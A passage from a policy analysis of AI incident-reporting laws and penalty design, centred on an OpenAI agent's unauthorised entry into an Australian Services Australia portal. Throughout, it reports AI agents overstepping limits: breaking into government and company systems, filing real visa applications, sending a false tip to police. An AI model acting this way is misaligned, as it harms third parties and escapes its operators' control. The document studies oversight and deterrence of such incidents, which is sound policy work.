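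They also have to decide when the reporting period starts. Under most laws, it starts when the company discovers the incident. European data protection regulators treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and they allow a short investigation first. Starting the period only when a company finished its inquiries would reward companies for waiting until their account was complete, as OpenAI did. Starting it when the company had good reason to believe something had happened would avoid this.

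A reporting deadline that runs from discovery gives a company no reason to look for incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police in July, that Anthropic detected it in late September, and that the police learned what had happened in early October. Anthropic would probably have met such a deadline of 15 days, despite the delay of more than two months. Only a separate duty to monitor agents would shorten that kind of delay.

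Short deadlines can work if the first report can be brief. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers cybersecurity in essential services, an operator sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. Staged reports would have addressed OpenAI's reason for waiting, because the company could have sent two paragraphs in August and the complete account in September.

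Incident reports can go to a regulator, a national cyber agency, the public agency whose system was breached, or some combination of these. The breached agency needs the report first because it can fix the vulnerability. A central authority also needs it because it can see whether the same agent has accessed other agencies' systems.

California requires an incident report to include only the date, a short plain description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires much more, including the chain of events, the harm, the response and a root cause analysis. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, recommends that lawmakers also specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer.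 Both measures would help with problems of proof when an agent works through relay services.

Finally, the law has to specify who may see the report and what penalty a company faces for not reporting. Without a penalty, companies could treat reporting as voluntary. The penalty also has to cover false or badly incomplete reports, or a company could meet the deadline with a sentence that reveals nothing.

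### What the current laws require

AI laws require developers to report incidents, but most set a high threshold of harm. General cyber laws have lower thresholds, but the operator of the damaged system has to make the report.

| Rule and start date | Who reports, and to whom | Triggering event | Deadline | Would it have covered the Medicare entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (August 2025; Commission can enforce since August 2026) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | Probably not |
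| EU Code of Practice (July 2025, voluntary) | Companies that signed it, including OpenAI, to the AI Office | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harms, all from awareness of the model's involvement | Arguably |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Frontier developers, to the state Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No |
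| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | No |
| EU NIS2 directive (October 2024, through national laws) | Operators of essential and important services, to a national cyber authority | An incident with a significant impact on the operator's service | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | No |
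| US CIRCIA (when its final rule takes effect) | Operators of critical infrastructure, to the federal cyber agency CISA | A substantial cyber incident at the operator | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after paying a ransom | No |
| Australia, Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (reporting since July 2022) | Operators of listed infrastructure, to the Australian Signals Directorate | A cyber incident affecting the infrastructure | 12 hours if it significantly affects availability; otherwise 72 hours | No |
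| Australia, Cyber Security Act (May 2025) | Larger businesses and infrastructure operators, to the federal government | Paying a ransom after a cyber incident | 72 hours from the payment | No |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but developers have no duties under it until 1 January 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, starts at the same time and has the same 72-hour window. Nobody has to report under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) until CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency missed its statutory deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026.

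### The Medicare case under the AI laws

The European rules come closest to covering the case, but one difficulty is that the model that entered the portal was never on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company uses only internally may still fall under the AI Act. The Act's preamble supports this up to a point, since it excludes a developer's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. A research model that helps a company build its next product is a borderline case.

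The harm test is the bigger obstacle. Nobody died, the portal kept running, no personal information appears to have leaked, and the damage to property was slight. The Code of Practice is more promising because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, as a separate category with a five-day deadline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare entry by 12 August, so if the entry was serious enough to qualify, the report was due by 17 August, 24 days before the email to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which has no duty to pass such information to the Australian government.

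Lawyers disagree even about the July break-in at Hugging Face, which was far more serious. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) treat that incident as reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think it arguably fell outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused none of the listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that its guidance is not binding.

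OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office anyway. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The reporting duty had not given the Commission a full record, since it still had to ask how many incidents there were.

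The Medicare case would have fallen well short of California's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI notes that state officials considered the Hugging Face break-in itself too minor to require a report under SB 53. The law's only reporting category that does not require injury or catastrophic harm covers a model that deceives its own developer, and nothing on the public record suggests that the Medicare agent did so. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due on 27 August, 15 days after the internal record and two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the American states' definition.

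These thresholds are so high partly because legislators were worried about catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage. A statistics office could lose all its confidential business returns without reaching either figure.

### The Medicare case under the cyber laws

General cyber laws would not have required OpenAI to report, for a different reason. They place the duty on the organisation whose system or service is affected, and OpenAI's were not. The drafters had good reason for this, since intruders do not normally report their own intrusions. In the Medicare case, however, the company behind the intrusion found out first and was willing to report it, while the victim did not know about it for 83 days.

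NIS2 and CIRCIA would not have applied anyway, because they do not cover an Australian government agency. Australia's infrastructure law requires reports from the operators of listed assets, and its Cyber Security Act deals with ransom payments, but none were made in this case.

Whether Services Australia would have met a 72-hour rule depends on when the agency became "aware". Staff confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day, so they would have met a deadline counted from confirmation. But they had opened OpenAI's email at 2.12 pm the previous Friday. If the 72 hours began then, the deadline would have passed on Monday afternoon, before they had told anyone outside the agency. If they began when the email arrived, it would have passed in the early hours of Sunday. Any duty on developers should come with an equally clear duty on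 the agencies that receive their reports.

### A definition that would fit

The US government has written a definition of an incident that suits AI agents better. In October 2026, three federal agencies, including CISA and the standards institute NIST, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents. According to Hoefer, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or safeguards. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system itself.

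Another case that Anthropic disclosed in October shows the difference. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. A hacking law or an ordinary cyber reporting rule would not cover this, but the department would want to know about it.

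The White House's AI task force said that month that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. But Fischer and Presta say no federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent failures on faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented, and suggests that Congress could set up a reporting regime. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among ten things missing from the country's AI rules.

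### Recommendations 3 and 4 of the Australian review

Australia's government was already considering mandatory incident reporting before most of its ministers knew about the Medicare intrusion. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026), from a journalist's newsletter, reported on 18 September that the proposed national AI standards included such a requirement. The Prime Minister's office learned of OpenAI's email a day later.

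The rapid review that followed went further, recommending that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, among other things (Recommendation 3). It also recommended that the government explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting disclosures by AI developers and others in a way "analogous to existing Limited Use protections" (Recommendation 4, as quoted in Bot Mutiny).

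The government accepted both, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the review itself creates no reporting duty and sets no start date for one. According to Information Age, ministers have said that the planned AI safety regulator will be able to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The bill due in 2027 will need to define "rapidly" in hours or days.

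The reporting requirement will also need a narrower trigger than "misaligned behaviour", which could describe any answer a developer did not want its model to give. A workable trigger might cover any case in which an agent bypasses or tries to bypass an access control on a computer outside the company, or submits something to a live public service without instructions. That would cover the Medicare entry, the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip, but not a chatbot's rude reply. It would also exclude aggressive probing that bypassed no control, such as heavy traffic to a public website, so legislators would have to add a volume test if they wanted those cases reported.

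Near misses are a valuable part of mandatory reporting. The US federal practices define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. Under a near-miss rule, OpenAI could not have chosen whether to disclose the failed attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If OpenAI had been reporting failed attempts since March, when the first clear one happened, Australian agencies might have had three months' warning.

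A well-known aviation accident shows what can happen when companies don't share such warnings. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told the other airlines.

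A reporting duty limited to frontier developers would miss some incidents. When a customer runs the agent, the developer may hold no logs and learn nothing, so the customer would also need a duty to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's new regulation, calls for independent reporting that also covers freely downloadable models and the agents people build on them. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer would be watching such an agent, and the person running it might have good reason not to report it. Reports would have to come from victims and outside researchers, as they did when Transluce found the probing of American and Canadian government sites. SB 53 requires California to accept reports from the public, and an Australian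 law could do the same.

### Protecting reports without excusing the conduct

A useful incident report explains what failed, which safeguards were missing and when staff first noticed. As Hoefer observes, a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would find the same information just as valuable. A company that expects its own report to be the main evidence against it will tell its lawyers to write as little as possible. But if the law gives companies too much protection for reporting, one could run a dangerous agent without supervision and escape any sanction by reporting promptly.

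Australia's "limited use" rules try to protect organisations that report cyber incidents without forgiving the underlying conduct. Since late 2024, the rules have applied to information about cyber incidents that organisations voluntarily give the Australian Signals Directorate or the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Officials may use the information to respond to the incident, but not to investigate or take enforcement action over most civil and regulatory breaches by the organisation that supplied it. Courts generally cannot admit it as evidence against that organisation. A regulator can still use the same facts if it obtains them through its own powers, which is why the government says that limited use is not a "safe harbour".

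Parliament could not extend these rules to AI developers unchanged. It wrote them mainly for the victims of attacks, and OpenAI was not the victim of the Medicare intrusion. The rules also cover voluntary disclosures, whereas Recommendation 3 concerns compulsory ones. A company that must report needs less encouragement to do so, though protection may still make its report more candid.

Other laws vary in how far they protect organisations that report incidents. CIRCIA bars courts from receiving a report as evidence and restricts regulators' use of information they learn solely from it. NIS2 provides only that notifying does not by itself increase an organisation's liability. Under German data protection law, the authorities can use a company's breach notification in proceedings to fine that company only with its consent. GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours before settling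 on one, which seems sensible given how little anyone knows about their effect on AI companies.

Under a limited-use rule, a regulator in the Medicare case would still have had plenty of evidence. It could not have used OpenAI's email of 10 September to prove that the controls in June were poor, but it could have demanded the logs and training records, which existed before the email and do not become privileged because the company described them in it. It could also have penalised the 29-day delay in reporting, if the statute allowed it to use the report's date to prove lateness. Parliament included an exception of this kind in the ransom-payment rules, which let the government use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself.

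There is a good case for going no further than this. Full immunity makes most sense for individuals who would otherwise hide honest mistakes, and least sense for a large company that chose the experiment and expects to profit from it. A regulator can still reward candour by reducing the penalty for a company that reported early and completely. In any version, it seems necessary for the protection to lapse if the report is late or misleading, and to cover only the report itself, so that a company cannot shield damaging records by attaching them.

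### Evidence from other reporting duties

The best-known study of notification laws is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti. Starting in 2003, American states began requiring organisations to tell people when their personal data had leaked. The states did so at different times, which let the researchers compare them. They used consumers' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, adjusted for lasting differences between states and for national trends, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect.

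A 6.1% reduction is worthwhile but modest, and reporting incidents that involve AI agents might not have a similar effect. Part of the reduction presumably came from consumers who cancelled cards or watched their accounts after a warning, and nobody can do the equivalent when an agent reads a portal's configuration files. Companies may also have improved their security to avoid sending an embarrassing letter, and AI companies could respond the same way. Reporting could also lead the operator of the breached system to repair it, an effect the study did not examine.

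Aviation gives more reason to expect candour. After the Dulles crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots did not trust the body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no enforcement powers, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and began removing the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations are not protected. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

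In 2001 Denmark made confidential incident reporting mandatory in aviation and gave those who reported protection from punishment, except in cases such as accidents and sabotage. Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by the Global Aviation Information Network. Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other roughly tripled. Flying is very unlikely to have suddenly become more dangerous, so most such events must have gone unreported before.

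Neither scheme proves that reporting prevented accidents, because aviation was becoming safer for many other reasons. Pilots and controllers are also individuals who worry about their jobs and share the risk of the next crash, so their concerns differ from those of an AI company preparing to sell shares.

Research suggests that many companies stay silent when the news is bad. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed American companies had disclosed with attacks that they had withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month when a disclosed attack became known and by about 3.6% for a withheld one. The most likely explanation is that managers tend to hide the more severe attacks, though investors may also have been punishing the concealment. Uber, for example, paid hackers $100,000 in 2016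 after they took the data of 57 million people, and told the public only a year later, although state laws required notification. A jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

Under-reporting is at least as likely with AI agents, because outsiders rarely see what happens during a training run. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

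One small piece of evidence fits the opposing view that even an unclear duty can prompt a cautious company to report. On 8 September, Hennis (2026) wrote about OpenAI's European report on the Hugging Face break-in, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. This was two days before OpenAI told Services Australia anything, so the company had reported to a regulator that could fine it before it told a government that had no such rule. The comparison is imperfect because the break-in was already public and OpenAI had little left to hide.

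### Too many reports and too few readers

A short deadline and a penalty for not reporting encourage companies to report everything. When the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, Britain's regulator received about 500 calls a week on its breach line. Roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to the regulator's staff, that they didn't need to report anything. AI companies could file far more reports, given that OpenAI had billions of runs to search through.

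Compliance reporting also draws scarce cyber staff away from responding to incidents. *a harder target*, an essay on Australian cyber policy, notes that the Department of Home Affairs concedes this in its own review of the national strategy.

The number of reports should be manageable if urgent and routine ones go through different channels. Developers would have to report a successful intrusion within a day or two. Near misses could go into a regular summary, like the one large developers in California already send the state every three months on their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers could also group related events, so the 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education's website would be one entry.

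A harder objection is that the authorities may not read what they receive. Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock, yet OpenAI's email lay unopened for a day and a half. In 2024 the national auditor, ANAO, had already warned that arrangements for managing cyber incidents at Services Australia and another agency were only "partly effective", according to the Australian Computer Society's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations from the audit.

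The unopened email is a reason to improve how agencies receive reports, but it does not justify letting developers stay silent. Even with that delay and a weekend in between, Services Australia confirmed the weakness within six days of receiving the message, whereas OpenAI had taken at least 29 days to send it. A foreign company also cannot be expected to know which of hundreds of agencies check their inboxes. A single national contact point, staffed at all hours and required to alert the affected agency at once, would solve this problem. The Australian Signals Directorate would be an obvious candidate because it already receives reports from infrastructure operators.

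### Disclosure that helps attackers

An incident report may describe an unfixed weakness in a public system. Tony Burke, the Australian minister responsible for cybersecurity, said in November that AI had cut the time to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). If that is even roughly right, a leaked report could do more damage than the original incident.

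A central store of such reports would also be a tempting target. In 2023, the EU was drafting a law that would give manufacturers 24 hours to report flaws that attackers were already exploiting. More than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that governments would then hold a database of unpatched weaknesses, which intruders could steal or intelligence agencies could misuse.

These are reasons to limit what goes into the first report and who can read it. The national contact point needs to know which agency is affected, when the agent got in and how urgent the matter is. The technical method can go directly to the agency repairing the system, over a secure channel, not a public inbox. Public disclosure can wait. Information Age reported that documents the government tabled in the Medicare case show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. A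 statute could set the order by requiring the company to tell the agency first and giving the agency a fixed period to make repairs.

Incident details should not stay secret indefinitely, because other agencies may run the same software and the public has an interest in knowing how often incidents happen. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. A similar limit would suit public systems, with earlier publication if the agency finishes its repairs sooner.

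## Fines and whether they deter

Companies that breach Australia's planned AI safety rules will face financial penalties, but the government gave no amounts when it announced them on 10 November, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A developer has no financial reason to change if the fine costs less than the precautions it skipped. If fines are far too large, developers may give up useful work to avoid them.

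### How large a fine should be

Jeremy Bentham worked out the main idea in the eighteenth century. The modern theory began with the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968 (Becker 1974).

Suppose an offence does harm worth H, and the authorities catch the offender and collect a fine F with probability p. The offender would then pay pF on average, which equals the harm when F = H/p. An offender who faces that fine will go ahead only if it expects to gain more than the harm it does. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, add the cost of imposing the fine, k, because the public also bears that cost in each successful case. The full fine is then H/p + k.

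In an invented case, an AI agent breaks into a public agency's website, and the agency spends $2 million on investigation and repairs. If one intrusion in four ends in a fine, the fine should be $2 million divided by 0.25, or $8 million. If imposing the fine costs the regulator $500,000, it should rise to $8.5 million.

A company deciding whether to spend money on precautions compares the expected fine, pF, with G, the amount it gains by skipping them. The fine deters the company only if pF is greater than G. If the precautions in the example cost $1 million, an $8 million fine is enough, because the company would expect to pay $2 million to save $1 million. If they cost $3 million, the same fine does not deter it, and the regulator would need to charge more than $12 million.

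| Chance that the company pays | Fine that reflects $2 million of harm | Fine that outweighs a $3 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4 million | More than $6 million |
| 25% | $8 million | More than $12 million |
| 10% | $20 million | More than $30 million |
| 5% | $40 million | More than $60 million |

The two columns differ because the harm rule allows some offences. If a company gains $3 million by doing $2 million of harm, society is $1 million better off, and the offence remains profitable under the formula. That is reasonable for a factory that pollutes while making useful goods. It is harder to accept for intrusions into government computers, where the agency never agreed to the exchange and the company keeps the gain. Bentham's rule, which Becker quotes, was that the punishment must exceed "the advantage of the offense". A legislature that wants to stop intrusions, rather than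 just charge for them, should set the fine by whichever of the two calculations gives the larger figure.

The example also assumes that skipping precautions always leads to an intrusion. If it does so only half the time, the company's chance of paying falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the fine needed to outweigh a $3 million gain doubles to $24 million. A regulator can avoid such large fines by penalising the missing precautions themselves, whether or not an intrusion follows. Polinsky and Shavell compare this to fining a shipper for a substandard oil tank instead of waiting for a spill. The expected harm from a careless run would be $1 million, half of $2 million, so with the same one-in-four chance of detection, a $4 million fine would be enough to match it. But an inspector would have to find the missing precautions without an intrusion to reveal them.

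### When the harm, the gain and the odds are uncertain

Nobody has put a figure on the harm from the Medicare intrusion. The statistics were not personal, and the information the agent took has since become public, as ABC News noted. Counting only staff time and repairs, someone might value the harm at $200,000, which gives a fine of $800,000 if the chance of paying is one in four. Adding $20 million for lost public trust in official data systems, which no accountant can measure, would raise the fine about a hundredfold, to more than $80 million.

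Trust has practical value to a statistics office because households and firms that doubt its confidentiality may answer its surveys less fully or not at all. But an intrusion into a portal of published tables is weak evidence that trust has been damaged. An agency would need stronger evidence, such as a fall in response rates after the news broke, to persuade a court to count that damage.

The company's gain is often easier to estimate, because part of it appears in the company's accounts. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long set fines by calculating what a polluter saved when it delayed or avoided spending on equipment, and adding an amount for the seriousness of the violation. For an AI developer, the equivalent saving would include the cost of employing monitoring staff and of serving agents stored copies of web pages. The developer may also gain time, whose value is harder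 to estimate. If training on the live internet brings a better model to market a month sooner, that month could be worth far more than the monitoring would have cost.

The chance of detection is the least certain of the three. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Medicare entry, the chance of a fine might have been close to zero. At a 1% chance, the fine for $2 million of harm would need to be $200 million.

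Becker's theory implies that a government could save money by catching few offenders and fining them as heavily as possible, because investigators are expensive and a large fine costs little more to impose than a small one. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons not to go that far. People think it unfair to ruin one offender for something that many others got away with. Very high fines for every offence also remove marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose a less harmful offence. For example, a developer whose agent has just broken into a server can still stop the run, delete the copied files and warn the agency, but it has no financial reason to do any of this if it already faces the maximum fine.

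Judges' experience also counts against relying on rare, heavy fines. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to a change in the likelihood of conviction than to a change in the punishment, though he added that none of the prominent theories of crime explained why. For AI agents, that likelihood depends mostly on logs, monitoring and reporting duties, so these would probably deter more than a tenfold increase in the maximum penalty.

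### Maximum penalties in December 2026

Maximum fines under existing laws vary widely. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, its last full financial year. The table shows each maximum as a share of that revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine for a company | Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | Would it have applied to the Medicare entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or about $390 million | Doubtful, because the Act's rules may not cover it |
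| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.008% | No, unless OpenAI also broke its own published safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.008%, then 0.023% | No |
| Australian Privacy Act, serious breaches | The greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit obtained or, if a court cannot work out the benefit, 30% of adjusted turnover | About 0.25% for the A$50 million figure | No, unless the agent took personal information |

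The European fine is the only AI-specific penalty that grows with the company. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can impose it on a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for documents or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This second ground may be used first. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is also easier to prove that a company's answer left something out than to settle whether the Act covers a model that escaped from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that lawyers may argue about for years.

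California's maximum fine of $1 million is very small for companies of this size. OpenAI earned that much about every 40 minutes at its 2025 rate. Even if the state catches every violation, a $1 million fine cannot outweigh a $3 million saving from breaking the law. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It applies if a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited statement, or breaks its own safety framework. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, but legislators cut it to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

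Supporters of SB 53 can fairly reply that its main purpose is disclosure. A company may fear the fine less than a public finding that it lied about safety, and each further violation can bring another penalty. The law's penalties suit paperwork failures reasonably well, but they would be a poor model for a law meant to make developers spend heavily on controlling their agents.

The heaviest fines in this field often concern personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, a larger share than the AI Act allows for general-purpose models. Australia's privacy penalties are also far above California's and New York's. Since the Medicare agent is not known to have taken any personal information, a privacy regulator would have had little to penalise. An agent could read a statistics office's passwords, alter its published tables or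 copy unreleased economic figures without triggering these laws, though any of these could do more damage than leaking a few names and addresses.

### Choosing what to count

A fixed maximum fine is easy to understand, but it deters less as companies grow. SB 53's stricter duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at that threshold and 0.008% for OpenAI.

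Basing fines on a share of turnover solves that problem but creates others. Turnover measures neither the harm nor the gain, so a large company could pay far more than a small one for the same intrusion. The legislature also has to decide which turnover counts. The EU uses worldwide turnover, whereas the Australian Privacy Act uses "adjusted turnover", which excludes sales with no connection to Australia. If Australia accounted for a hypothetical 2% of OpenAI's revenue, a fine of 30% of Australian turnover would be about $78 million, a fifth of the European maximum.

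Some AI laboratories raise billions from investors before they sell anything, so a fine of 3% of their revenue would be zero. The EU deals with this through its alternative maximum of €15 million. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $50 million and then $150 million. That approach suits models deployed internally, because a developer pays for training whether or not it releases the model.

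When a law sets fines per violation, the maximum depends on how violations are counted. With a maximum of $1 million per violation, the 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education's website could bring a fine of up to $200 billion if each request counted as a violation, but only $1 million if the whole episode counted as one. Australia's Federal Court faced this problem in October 2025, when it imposed the first civil penalty under the Privacy Act. Hackers had taken the records of about 223,000 people from Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company. The court counted a separate breach for each person. The maximum at the time was A$2.22 million per breach, so the theoretical total was almost A$500 billion, but the court ordered the company to pay A$5.8 million.

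A daily penalty works better for a failure that continues, such as a late report. If a law charged $1 million for each day a report was late, OpenAI's delay of at least 29 days would have cost it at least $29 million, and it would have had a new reason each day to write to Services Australia. The pathology case suggests that without a daily penalty, courts may give delay little weight. Of the A$5.8 million penalty, A$4.2 million was for poor security, A$800,000 for failing to assess the breach promptly and A$800,000 for notifying the regulator late.

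Regulators can also take away the gain and then add a penalty. Taking the gain alone cannot deter, because a company would be no worse off if caught and better off if not. The Australian Privacy Act's multiplier of three can be justified as making up for the chance that a company never pays, but it outweighs the gain only if the chance of paying is more than one in three.

The same arithmetic can be used to set a reduced fine for companies that report themselves. In the invented case, a company that stays silent faces a 25% chance of an $8 million fine, so its expected fine is $2 million. If the regulator charges slightly less than that for coming forward, the company will prefer to report. If the chance of detection were only 5%, the full fine would be $40 million and the reduced one would still be just under $2 million. The discount therefore has to be larger when the offence is harder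 to detect, about 75% when the chance of detection is 25% and about 95% when it is 5%. Polinsky and Shavell point out that such discounts barely weaken deterrence, save investigators' time and can limit the damage, as when a shipper reports an oil spill early.

However, a discount for self-reporting, like a reporting deadline, gives a developer no reason to search its logs. The regulator would therefore still need to charge the full fine when outsiders discover an incident the developer should have noticed. It would also have to end the discount when the reporting deadline passes, or companies would wait to see whether anyone else found out before reporting.

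### Evidence from mills, nurseries and privacy regulators

Some of the best evidence that fines change companies' behaviour comes from American pulp and paper mills. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by more than 200 large mills between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. They compared violations before and after regulators fined a mill, allowing for differences between plants and other influences on pollution. One additional fine reduced the rate of violations across the state by about two-thirds the following year. The effect was almost as strong on other mills as on the fined mill, apparently because managers concluded the regulator had become more willing to punish. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

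In a later study, *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2008), Shimshack and Ward found that even mills well within their limits reduced their discharges when enforcement increased. Discharges vary by chance, so a cautious manager leaves a margin below the limit. AI developers also cannot fully predict what an agent will do, so a credible fine might lead them to leave a margin too.

American law required mills to measure their discharges and report them to the authorities regularly, so the fines worked in a setting where regulators had a good chance of seeing a violation. The important difference with AI developers is that nobody measures how often AI agents enter computers without authorisation. A fine for one known intrusion may not deter a developer that expects its own to remain hidden.

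A small fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe a 20-week experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Late collections at the six centres rose to roughly twice their earlier rate and stayed there after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

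The most likely explanation is that parents had felt guilty about inconveniencing the teachers, and then came to see the extra time as something they could buy cheaply. To the objection that fines let people buy offences, Becker had replied that any punishment is a price, and that a prison term is paid in time instead of money. His reply is logically sound, but the experiment suggests that putting a price on an act can change what people think of it.

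AI companies may not behave just like these parents. The fine was tiny, the experiment covered ten nurseries, and parents knew the teachers personally. Companies also already treat most precautions as a cost. Still, some developers may now hold back from risky experiments because their staff think it is wrong to intrude on other people's computers, and a trivial fixed fine could weaken that attitude while adding little deterrence.

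Research on companies more broadly gives modest support for fines. In *What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson, Melissa Rorie and Mariel Alper combined the results of 58 studies. They found weak evidence that laws or punishments alone deter corporate offending, and a clearer effect from combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties and education. The review cannot show what a particular fine would achieve, because the studies covered very different offences and many could not establish causation. Its results do suggest that a regulator that only issues fines would probably deter less than one that combines them with other measures.

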